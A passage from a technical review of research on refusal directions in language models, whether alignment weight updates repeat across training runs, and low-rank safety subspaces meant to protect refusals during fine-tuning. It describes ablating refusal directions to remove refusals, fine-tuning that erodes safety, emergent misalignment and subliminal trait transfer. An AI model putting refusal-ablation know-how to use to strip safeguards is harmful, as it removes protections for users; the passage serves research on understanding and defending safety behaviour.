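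Phi-3-mini was the only target in which the extra prompts made ablation work less well. Recovery fell from 21–69%, depending on the source, to 4–13%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to their scaling of activations to unit length. Phi's own direction also fails to remove refusals when computed from scaled activations, and the carried directions had come to match that faulty direction closely.

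The gap between 88% and 102% in the table supports the same conclusion. The two maps have almost the same coverage score, 0.96 and 0.97, but the second used harmful and harmless prompts from the same datasets as the refusal direction. Those prompts should help a map that rebuilds the target's direction, because the direction that a difference of means recovers depends on the prompts.

Armstrong and colleagues built the direction in the target model from the same unlabelled prompts. With 16 prompts of each kind, a difference of means computed in the target had 97% of the native effect, compared with 103% for the carried direction. They also tried the main axis of variation among those prompts, using the two categories only to choose its sign, and it had 92%. They conclude that carrying a refusal direction across "saves no labeling" but shows that the mechanism corresponds across models.

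The first conclusion is right. The second does not follow from the 102%, because a direction that the map rebuilt rather than carried across would score the same. The study's best control does not rule out rebuilding, because it put random source directions only through the ordinary-question map. The coverage score can't distinguish the two possibilities either, because both require prompts that vary along the direction.

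The 54% result is better evidence because the ordinary questions were not chosen to contrast harmful requests with harmless ones, so the map had no obvious way to pick up the target's refusal direction from them. Random source directions sent through the same map had no effect, so the result must reflect a real correspondence between the models. The correctness direction also supports this. When the map was fitted on enough unlabelled answers, the carried direction recovered 88% of the effect of the target's own direction, whereas the main axis of variation among the same answers in the target scored below the no-intervention baseline. A linear map can therefore carry a distinction that is not evident from the fitting prompts.

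Other studies have also fitted maps without examples of the contrast being transferred. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their ridge maps on neutral text alone, and the maps still preserved most of the accuracy of truthfulness and sentiment probes. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, used only benign data to carry safety directions from language models into image and video generators, and report that the directions still worked.

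### A rotation in place of a linear map

Bosco and Srinivasan tried to rule out rebuilding by restricting the map to a rotation. Their models differ more from one another than those of Armstrong and colleagues. The sources were two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the main target was Falcon-Mamba 7B, a *state-space model*. It has no attention and passes information between tokens through a recurrent state.

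They had good reason to distrust ridge maps. When they sent random source directions through one, the results had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction, while two unrelated directions at this width would have a cosine of about 0.016. The ridge map evidently pulls all sorts of inputs toward the refusal direction. For the random control, they therefore removed the component along the target's refusal direction. This makes the control a fair test of whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, but it also removes the pull toward refusal that one would want to measure.

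Ablating a refusal direction rotated from Llama or Mistral weakened Falcon-Mamba's refusals about as much as ablating its own. Falcon-Mamba originally gave unsafe answers to 10.5% of harmful requests. Ablating its own direction raised this to 41.5%, ablating Llama's rotated direction to 44.0% and ablating Mistral's to 45.0%, while the random controls left it at about 9%. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, where ablating the rotated direction gave 54.7% but ablating a random one already gave 32.3%. In Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, the effect depended heavily on which component was edited.

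The result depends on standardising every coordinate to the same variance before fitting the rotation. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation to raw activations, the rotated directions had cosines of only 0.68 (from Llama) and 0.35 (from Mistral) with Falcon-Mamba's own, and ablating them barely changed its behaviour. Standardising first raised both cosines to 0.998. In raw activations, a few coordinates with very large variance largely determine the rotation, and they may have little to do with refusal.

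Standardising is sensible, but it changes what the test shows. Let $D_S$ and $D_T$ be diagonal matrices that hold the standard deviations of the source's and the target's coordinates. In terms of raw activations, the whole map is

$$D_T\,R\,D_S^{-1},$$

which stretches and shrinks coordinates as well as rotating them. It is still much more constrained than a ridge map. But a pure rotation would have shown that refusal is similarly prominent in both models, and the raw cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 suggest that it isn't.

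A rotation doesn't rule out rebuilding either, because Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their rotation on harmful and harmless prompts. If the pairs were shuffled only within each group, the best rotation would still send one model's refusal direction onto the other's, apart from sampling noise. Their control with mismatched prompts can't detect this because, as in the study of repeated training runs, it appears to break up the groups as well as the individual pairs.

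Bosco and Srinivasan also tested the map on XSTest's eight categories of unsafe prompts, fitting a harm probe and the rotation on seven categories at a time and testing them on the eighth. Across categories, the scores of the rotated probe and the target's own probe had a correlation of 0.99. On discrimination, the hardest category, they scored 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. A map that had merely found the target's own axis would also produce this pattern, contrary to what Bosco and Srinivasan argue, because a rotated probe that is nearly the same vector as the target's own probe gives nearly the same scores on every prompt and so does badly on the same categories.

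Their experiment with few labels is more convincing. They gave two methods the same 4 to 64 target prompts. One computed a direction directly in Falcon-Mamba as a difference of means, and the other fitted a map to carry Llama's direction across. On a category of harm that neither method had seen, the carried direction was better at every sample size. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of benign prompts, it caught 74.2% of harmful ones, compared with 62.8% for the direction computed in Falcon-Mamba. The carried direction should have done no better if the map had only rebuilt the difference of means from those prompts, so some information must have come from Llama. However, the experiment covers only harm detection in one pair of models, and the advantage disappeared on familiar categories, where both methods were near their ceiling.

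Running the shuffle within groups as an actual control could distinguish carrying a direction across from rebuilding it in general. If recovery stayed near 100%, the map would need only the two groups. If recovery fell, the size of the drop would measure how much it depends on matching individual prompts. Neither study reports this control, though both already have the data for it.

### Two studies of small models

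The main contrary evidence comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026), which concerns a different kind of direction. Syed used insecure code to fine-tune four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. Afterwards the models put code into their answers to questions unrelated to programming. Syed computed the direction as the difference between the mean last-layer activations with and without this fine-tuning, then tested whether subtracting it reduced the number of answers, out of 115, that contained stray code.

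Subtracting the direction within a model removed between 21 and 51 answers with stray code. Random directions of the same length did almost nothing, except in Gemma, where the result depended on the random seed. When ridge maps carried directions between models, six of the twelve carried directions had an effect, removing between 13 and 46 such answers. But for all six, a random direction of the same length removed at least half as many. Syed concludes that carried directions affect behaviour, but that the effect is not specific to them.

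The size of the push probably explains much of this. With Qwen as the target, random directions matched in length to Qwen's own direction had almost no effect, while those matched in length to the direction carried from Gemma removed at least 22 answers. Both tests used the same model and layer, so the obvious difference is length, and the vector carried from Gemma was probably much longer. A large enough push in any direction can stop a model from writing stray code. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling every direction to the same length and using the lowest strength that worked. Their outcome is also harder to produce by accident, because a disturbed model is more likely to stop writing code than to start refusing politely.

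The penalty in the ridge map may be another factor. Syed set λ to 1.0 for every pair, but activation scales differ widely between families. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Since the map multiplies each component by $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$, a fixed penalty shrinks directions from a model with small activations and barely changes those from a model with large activations. That would fit Syed's finding that Gemma's direction had an effect in all three other models and Llama's in none. The scales in Syed's models could be different, so this is only a guess.

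These objections weaken the case against transfer, but the study still isn't evidence for it, because none of the six carried directions passed the controls.

Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) covers a range of concepts in five models. Armstrong and colleagues cite its finding that transfer works for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that, over the 20 ordered pairs of these models, carried directions had the intended effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of carried directions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14).

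The native directions' results are so close to the baseline that these figures are little evidence for or against transfer. The recovery formula gives 5.3/2.3, or 230%, which is meaningless. This shows why Armstrong and colleagues included only targets whose own direction had a large effect.

The two studies' results also differ for small models. The two smallest targets of Armstrong and colleagues, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, reached recovery ratios of 97% and 102% once the fit included harmful and harmless prompts. The results might differ because the maps in Agarwal's study covered small models less well, or because the studies tested different concepts and refusal is an unusually easy direction to find. But Llama 3.2 1B was the target in six of the eight weakest runs with 16 prompts of each kind. Its own direction raised refusals by only about 50 percentage points, so random variation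 affects its recovery ratio more.

### Similar relations between prompts, different layers

All these experiments require choosing which source layer to connect to which target layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this choice in *SKIN-DEEP*, without fitting a map. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts of matched length. In each model, they looked for directions along which the aligned model's activations vary much more than the base model's, and found the layer where the two kinds of prompt are furthest apart.

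They then compared the models at those layers using CKA, which measures whether two models place the same prompts close together. All six pairs scored higher than in any run with shuffled prompts. However, the layers did not line up consistently across models. In some pairs, separation changed with depth in a similar way, but in others it rose in one model where it fell in the other.

The agreement between prompts has the same weakness as the fitted maps. Half of the prompts are harmful, so two models that only separate harmful from benign prompts would have a CKA above the shuffled baseline. Shuffling within each group would again be more informative.

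High CKA values can mislead for other reasons too. A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, used a version of CKA corrected for the upward bias from having few examples in many dimensions. Its highest values were about 0.2 for pairs from different families and 0.91 for two Llama models. Armstrong and colleagues report an average of 0.84 for ordinary CKA at middle layers, mostly for pairs from different families. Small-sample bias can't explain that figure, because shuffling the prompts reduced it to 0.01, but the choice of prompts might. Their nine domains include programming tasks and questions in Spanish, and any two competent models will separate such different prompts.

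The difference in layers is easier to confirm because it also appears in steering experiments. When Armstrong and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction at three depths, Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless prompt at a quarter and at half of its depth, but at most 6% at three quarters. Qwen2.5 72B refused none at the first two depths and all of them at the third. A map from the middle of Llama to the middle of Qwen would therefore reach a layer where adding even Qwen's own direction causes no refusals.

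The layer of greatest separation varies about as much among models from one family as it does between families, so post-training and the method of measurement must account for much of the difference. Lee and colleagues also measured eight models with their chat templates in place, several of them fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. The separation was greatest at layer 22 of 32 in one of Mistral's own instruction-tuned models, at layer 13 in Hermes 2 Pro and at layer 1 in Nous Hermes 2. They caution that the peak at layer 1 may reflect the format of the input, but the variation within the family is still about as large as that between families when this case is excluded.

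## Do alignment weight updates repeat across seeds, data and algorithms?

The repeated training runs showed that post-training the same base model twice gives nearly the same refusal direction. The weight updates may still differ, because many different weight changes can produce the same activations on a given set of prompts.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison in *LoRA*. They trained adapters for GPT-3 and used singular value decomposition to measure the subspace overlap between the leading directions of the thin matrix *A* from different runs. The top directions of a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter had an overlap above 0.5, but the other directions mostly did not match. Two rank-64 runs with different seeds shared several leading directions, more in the query matrices than in the value matrices, while two random matrices shared none. Hu and colleagues suggested that the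 remaining directions were mostly noise from training.

LoRA updates tend to be concentrated in fewer directions than their rank allows. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) measured this with effective rank, which counts directions but gives weak ones less weight. In a small Qwen model, adapters of rank 896 had an effective rank of 361, and adapters of higher rank used a smaller share of their rank.

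### Entries, subspaces and behaviour

Two updates can change the same entries of a matrix, write along the same singular directions, or have the same effect on behaviour, and none of these implies the others. Suppose a weight matrix takes in two numbers and puts out two. Harmful prompts arrive as (1, 1), and the model refuses if the first output is high enough. Training adds the update

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

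which raises the first output by 1. The table compares *P* with three other updates.

| Other update | *P*'s changed entries that it also changes | Overlap of output directions | Effect on the first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 100% | 1 | −1 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 100% | 0 | +1 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0% | 1 | +1 |

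The first update agrees with *P* on both geometric measures and makes the model refuse less. Each of the other two does not agree with *P* at all on one of those measures, but makes the model refuse exactly as *P* does.

### Repeating a run with a new seed

LoRA updates trained with different seeds differ mostly in their input directions. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions, with rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices. Updates from the same method with two different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. Their leading output directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.07 for their leading input directions.

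The starting values explain the difference. LoRA begins with *B* at zero and *A* random. If *G* is the gradient of the loss for the full matrix, the first step of plain gradient descent changes only *B*, and the update becomes

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A^\top A ,$$

where η is the learning rate. *G* determines the output directions and is the same for both seeds if they see the same data. The factor $A^\top A$ confines the input directions to the span of *A*'s rows, which is random. At rank 32 and Qwen3-4B's width of 2,560, two such spans have an expected overlap of about 0.01. Hu and colleagues compared the *A* matrices, so they may have understated how far their seeds agreed.

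Nikolich and colleagues also interpolated between the two seeds' updates and found that the loss rose by only 0.004 at the midpoint. The two solutions are therefore compatible, though this may only be because the updates change the same model too little to interfere with each other.

Full fine-tuning has no random *A*, but its updates still only partly repeat. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fully fine-tuned two small base models on instructions, Wikipedia text or Python code, and repeated each run with a new seed and a new sample of the data. Altaf also trained the Qwen model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The overlaps below use the top 16 output directions of each matrix.

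| Updates compared | Overlap, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Overlap, SmolLM2 360M | Cosine, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Cosine, SmolLM2 360M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two runs | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia, two runs | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.080 | 0.329 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| DPO, two runs | 0.28 | – | 0.084 | – |
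| DPO and DPO with half the labels swapped | 0.27 | – | 0.040 | – |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | – |

If each update is the sum of a part common to both runs and a part specific to one run, and these parts are all orthogonal, the cosine equals the common part's share of the squared length. That share would be 19% for Qwen's instruction update and 42% for SmolLM2's. Shared data could explain some of this overlap. The two Qwen runs had 19% of their examples in common, which would be enough to give a cosine of 0.19 if every example moved the weights equally far, in a direction orthogonal to the others. But the two Wikipedia runs shared only 1% of their text and still had a cosine of 0.08.

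These cosines are far below the 0.947 found between refusal directions from different post-training seeds. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but it fits the idea that quite different weight changes can produce similar activations.

Weight updates from training on instructions and on Wikipedia overlap at about five or six times the chance level, with cosines near zero. Altaf takes this to mean that fine-tuning favours certain directions whatever the data. The overlap between two alignment runs should therefore be compared both with chance and with the overlap between alignment and unrelated training, which is 0.2 in Qwen.

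The DPO control shows why the sign matters. Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, so there was no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the control preferred the better answer 51% of the time, compared with 65% and 74% for the two real runs. But its update overlapped with the first real run's about as much as the second real run's did. Only the cosine distinguished the control from the real runs, and it was just 0.001 between the control and the second real run. The overlap is the same for an update and its negative, as in the first row of the toy example.

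### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared individual weights in public models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they also use for DPO and similar methods. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

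They then checked whether separate runs changed the same weights. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets of weights that two runs changed, the one-sided overlap is

$$o_1 = \frac{|I_1\cap I_2|}{|I_1|}.$$

If the two sets of changed weights were independent, $o_1$ would on average equal the share of all weights that the second run changed. The last column of the table converts the figures into a correlation between the two sets, which is 0 for independent sets and 1 for identical ones.

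| What differs between the runs | $o_1$ (chance) | $o_2$ (chance) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) | 0.38 |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) | 0.26 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) | 0.33 |

Agreement is moderate in all three cases. The last row uses a different starting model, so it doesn't show that changing everything matters less than changing the data.

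Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well overall on the benchmarks as the originals, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights matched the originals' to within 0.00001. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but this is weak evidence. The learning rate was 0.0000005, so few weights may have moved by as much as 0.0001, and even the model before training might match that closely.

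### Rounding makes dense updates look sparse

Later work traces much of this sparsity to the number format. Most released models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, the available values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 20 steps in the same direction.

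Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that at each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient, but about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. Trainers usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up. In one run in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of the weights in the 32-bit copy stayed the same after an update.

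Supervised fine-tuning updates can look just as sparse. When Altaf stored the weights in bfloat16 during training, 77% to 98% of them never changed. The measured sparsity also depends on the tolerance used to count a weight as unchanged. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' models, 96.0% of the weights were unchanged at their usual tolerance, but 71.8% were at a much stricter one.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that the sparsity is superficial, since most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that the location of the changes is a property of the pretrained model. They compared five models that other groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model using different data and algorithms. In one block, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

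Rounding alone could produce this overlap. A smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, and all runs from one model start with the same small weights. Suppose half the weights are small and their stored values change with probability 66%, while the other half are large and change with probability 7%. Two runs with independent updates would then each change 36.5% of the weights, and 60% of the weights changed in one run would also change in the other. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost exactly these figures for two seeds.

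Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were disproportionately likely to change. They also rotated or reordered the weights of selected layers without changing what the model computes, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance. They take this as causal evidence that the model's geometry steers the updates. However, the intervention also moves the small weights to different positions, so rounding would produce the same result. Comparing only weights of similar size, or using the changes in the 32-bit copy, would distinguish the two explanations.

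Rounding also affects measures of rank. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the sparse updates have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. But rounding errors are nearly full-rank noise, so a count of non-zero directions will be high whatever the model learned. Altaf found that in OLMo 2 1B, only 13% of the directions in the preference-optimisation update and 3% of those in the reinforcement-learning update were stronger than rounding could produce.

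### Supervised and reinforcement updates

Jin, Lv and colleagues used an arithmetic card game to compare how far supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rotated the singular vectors of the weight matrices. They measured the rotation by principal angles. The curves for the two stages overlapped, starting at 25 to 30 degrees and rising towards 90. In contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rotated the leading directions much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

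The choice of directions may explain part of this conflict. If $W_0$ is the matrix before training, $\gamma_k$ the gap between its *k*-th and next singular values, and θ the largest angle by which the top-*k* subspace rotates, then

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\gamma_k},$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the update's largest singular value. Jin and colleagues kept all the singular vectors, including those with small and closely spaced singular values, which even a small update can rotate a long way. Zhu and colleagues looked at the top of the spectrum, where the gaps are wider.

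The formula also shows that a smaller update can't rotate the leading subspace as far, whatever the algorithm. In OLMo 2 1B, Altaf measured the supervised update at 9.8% of the size of the weights and the reinforcement-learning update at 0.3%. Less rotation may therefore be due to a smaller update rather than a different way of learning.

Two updates can rotate a model's singular vectors by the same amount but in different directions. When Jin and colleagues replaced the reinforcement-trained Llama model's singular vectors with those of the supervised one, its accuracy on a variant of the game with changed rules fell from 16.2% to 10.6%. In Qwen, accuracy fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also reports that restoring earlier singular vectors affects performance more than restoring singular values.

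Nikolich and colleagues compared the updates from different methods, using the same seed for all of them. They tried three versions of supervised fine-tuning (on all the solutions, on only the correct ones, and with solutions weighted by correctness), whose updates had cosines of about 0.97 with each other. DPO's update had a cosine of about 0.06 with these. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores groups of answers, gave an update that had a cosine of about 0.74 with the supervised fine-tuning update when it used the same fixed solutions, and 0.025 when it used the model's own new answers. The updates from two algorithms that both used new answers had a cosine of −0.16 with each other.

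Several things besides the algorithm could lower these cosines. DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller and far fewer examples. A tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the cosine between two supervised runs to about 0.55. Nikolich and colleagues report no second seed for learning from new answers, so the −0.16 has no baseline. The shared seed raises the cosines that are near 0.97, because all those runs started from the same *A*.

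They also describe a barrier between DPO and the supervised methods, meaning that loss rises when one interpolates between them. But the losses they give, 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, climb steadily to that of the DPO model, and a barrier requires a peak between the two models. The DPO model's loss is high because the test scores a bare answer, while the model writes a long solution first. It solved 93.5% of the test problems, close to the 94.0% solved by the model before training.

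*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which the cosines between supervised updates for different tasks were large in absolute value, while reinforcement learning updates were nearly orthogonal. Supervised updates do not always have such large cosines, since Altaf's had cosines below 0.01 when trained on different data.

### A universal subspace of weights

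Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, propose that networks with the same architecture share a small weight subspace regardless of their task. They combined the corresponding matrices from 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, each trained on a different instruction task, and found their main directions. In every layer, sixteen or fewer directions held most of the information. Adapters for tasks left out of the calculation still worked when projected onto this subspace, but became much worse when projected onto the remaining directions.

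The same pattern appeared in 500 image classifiers and in networks that generate pictures or three-dimensional shapes. None of these had learned to refuse requests, so the pattern cannot be specific to alignment. It is evidence about training in general, as are the overlaps Altaf found between instruction tuning and Wikipedia text.

Part of the shared structure may come from shared starting points. Kaushik and colleagues decompose the LoRA matrices *A* and *B* separately, and adapters that began with the same random *A* would share a subspace before any training. They also analysed the full weights of 50 fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models. When their method decomposes only one side of a matrix, it subtracts an average for each row or column, which leaves most of the pretrained matrix in place. The 50 matrices are then slightly changed copies of one matrix and will have the same leading directions.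 Subtracting the base model's weights first would remove this shared component.

One could test alignment updates by building the subspace from ordinary fine-tunes, then checking whether an alignment update falls outside it more than another ordinary update does. Kaushik and colleagues don't make this comparison in their main experiments. Researchers separately dispute whether any subspace is specific to safety.

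### Adding one model's update to another

The behavioural test is to add an alignment update to a different model. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of its chat version and added the difference to a copy of Llama 2 with further pretraining in Traditional Chinese:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{Chinese}} + (W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}).$$

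The new model followed instructions in Chinese and gave less toxic answers. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) added a safety update to the weights of models that had lost some of their safety in fine-tuning. This lowered the rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning.

The direction of a post-training update strongly affects a model's accuracy. Altaf added random updates of the same size as the real update to the Qwen3 0.6B base model, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. By contrast, shrinking the real update to about three quarters of its size raised the post-trained model's accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8%.

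Weight updates can be added only if they come from the same base model. Altaf found that the weights of the released supervised checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B have a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base, and 0.995 with a different checkpoint from late pretraining. Subtracting the wrong base checkpoint gives the difference between two unrelated models, but the stable rank of that difference still looks normal. The same mistake would make a base model's refusal direction look unrelated to the aligned model's.

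These successes show that one update works in several related models, but not that a second training run would produce the same update. To test that, one could remove from an update everything it shares with a second run's update and check whether the model still refuses.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that what a model learns from training data can depend heavily on its starting weights. A teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models.

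A short calculation shows why. Let both start from the same weights, and let *J* be the matrix that converts a small weight change into a change in the outputs on the training inputs. If the teacher's weights have moved by $\Delta_T$, its outputs have moved by $J\Delta_T$. One gradient step that reduces the student's squared distance from those outputs moves its weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

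The student's update therefore never points away from the teacher's, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. Two updates can agree because the models started from the same weights, even when their training data share no visible content.

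## Is there a low-rank safety subspace in the weights?

Much of what two alignment updates share also appears in updates from training on unrelated text. Refusal might still depend on a small, separate part of the update. If so, developers could find that part with a singular value decomposition and protect it during later fine-tuning.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, built an early defence on this idea. They took a chat model's alignment update, *V*, and multiplied later LoRA updates by

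$$V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top ,$$

which projects them onto the space spanned by *V*'s columns. They did this only in the layers where it changed the update's direction most, about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 7B Chat and up to 35% in Llama 3 8B Instruct. After training on 100 harmful examples, the projected Llama 2 model scored 1.18 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

However, the LoRA updates applied to the query and value matrices, which are square in Llama 2 7B, so *V* is square too. Rounding noise probably also gives it full rank. If so, the formula gives the identity matrix and the projection does nothing, so the effect may come from numerical error in the inversion.

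A faster version, $VV^\top/\|V\|_F$, scored better, at 1.055, but it is not a projection. It multiplies the component along each singular direction by $\sigma_i^2/\|V\|_F$. That favours the leading directions, but it also shrinks the whole update when $V$'s singular values are below 1. We can't tell how much the directions matter without a control that shrinks the LoRA update by the same overall amount but favours no direction.

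*SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that for Qwen 2, most projections were the same whether the subspace was built from the base model or from a model tuned on 500 safety examples. This is only weak evidence for a stable safety subspace, since a map that mostly rescales updates could also give similar results with either model.

### A few directions are enough to restore refusal

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, give better evidence for a low-rank safety subspace. They trained the Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B base models with DPO on 22,500 to 65,600 examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. Then they added only the leading singular directions of each alignment update to the base model. With three directions per weight matrix, most of the models answered none of 100 harmful requests. The Llama model trained on the most data needed six. Each Llama matrix has 4,096 singular directions, so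 a very small fraction of them was enough to make the model refuse plainly worded requests.

They then tested whether fine-tuning on GSM8K damages these directions. If $P_k$ projects onto the top *k* output directions of the alignment update $\Delta_A$, and $\Delta_F$ is the fine-tuning update, they compared

$$R_{\text{align}}=\frac{\|P_k\Delta_A\|_F}{\|\Delta_A\|_F} \quad\text{with}\quad R_{\text{ft}}=\frac{\|P_k(\Delta_A+\Delta_F)\|_F}{\|\Delta_A+\Delta_F\|_F}.$$

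At *k* = 10, the ratio $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$ was 0.39 for the Llama model aligned on the fewest examples and 0.56 for the one aligned on the most. Models with higher ratios tended to keep more of their safety. Perin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the leading directions.

The ratio can fall without any such loss, though, because $\Delta_F$ also makes the denominator larger. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the alignment update untouched and adds an unrelated update whose squared length is *s* times as large. For a matrix with *d* rows, we would then expect

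$$R_{\text{ft}}^2 \approx \frac{R_{\text{align}}^2 + s\,k/d}{1+s}.$$

The table applies this formula to the model aligned on 22,500 examples, with *s* chosen to match the first row.

| *k* | $R_{\text{align}}$ | $R_{\text{ft}}$, measured | $R_{\text{ft}}$, if nothing is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

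The match is close if the fine-tuning update is about 2.4 times as large as the alignment update, which is plausible because fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher. For the model aligned on 65,600 examples, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5. So the ratio may mainly reflect how large the alignment update was compared with the later one, and the figures don't clearly show that fine-tuning erased anything.

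Perin and colleagues also tried strengthening the leading directions before fine-tuning, by setting

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_0 + \Delta_A + \alpha P_k\Delta_A .$$

With *k* = 6 and α = 1.25, the share of harmful requests that Llama answered fell from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on Dolly, from 32% to 9% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Accuracy on school mathematics after GSM8K training fell only from 37.1% to 36.5%. Extending the whole alignment update instead made the model produce nonsense at a lower strength, which is some evidence that the leading directions are the useful ones.

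The benefit varied a lot. In Mistral, the rate after Alpaca training fell only from 69% to 66%. In one test with Llama, three repeats of the same procedure gave 12%, 38% and 77%. Even before fine-tuning, strengthening the directions lowered the helpfulness of the Llama model aligned on the most data from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5 and shortened some of its refusals to "No". The experiments show that pushing a model further along its alignment update can make refusal harder to remove, but without a control that strengthens six random or unrelated directions by the same amount, they don't show that these directions are specific to safety.

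### Choosing directions by their response to harmful prompts

The largest directions of an alignment update are not necessarily the ones that matter for safety, so Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose directions from activations in *LSSF*. They ran an aligned model on 128 harmful requests with refusals as answers and took the leading directions of each layer's outputs. To get a safety update, they trained the aligned model on 500 harmful examples and reversed the resulting weight change. They then projected the reversed change onto the chosen directions and added the result to models that had lost their safety.

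One of these was a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned to sort questions by topic, on data that included harmful examples. It refused 4% of the requests in AdvBench. The repair raised this to 100% and kept sorting accuracy at about 64%. The method of Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, which has no such projection, cut accuracy to 25%.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a set of adversarial requests. This raised its refusals on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but its score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 68 to 20 and its score for following instructions fell from 82 to 35. When they added only the projected part of this update to the original model, refusals rose to the same 98% and both scores stayed at their original levels. At least some of the update's harm to general ability was therefore unnecessary for refusal.

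Projection also makes an update smaller, and a smaller update might have kept the refusals and done less damage regardless of its direction. The study doesn't compare the projection with a scaled-down copy of the full update or with a projection onto a random subspace of the same size. The subspace also isn't always small. At a setting used in one of the tests, two matrices in the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions they kept, so one of them kept more than 30%.

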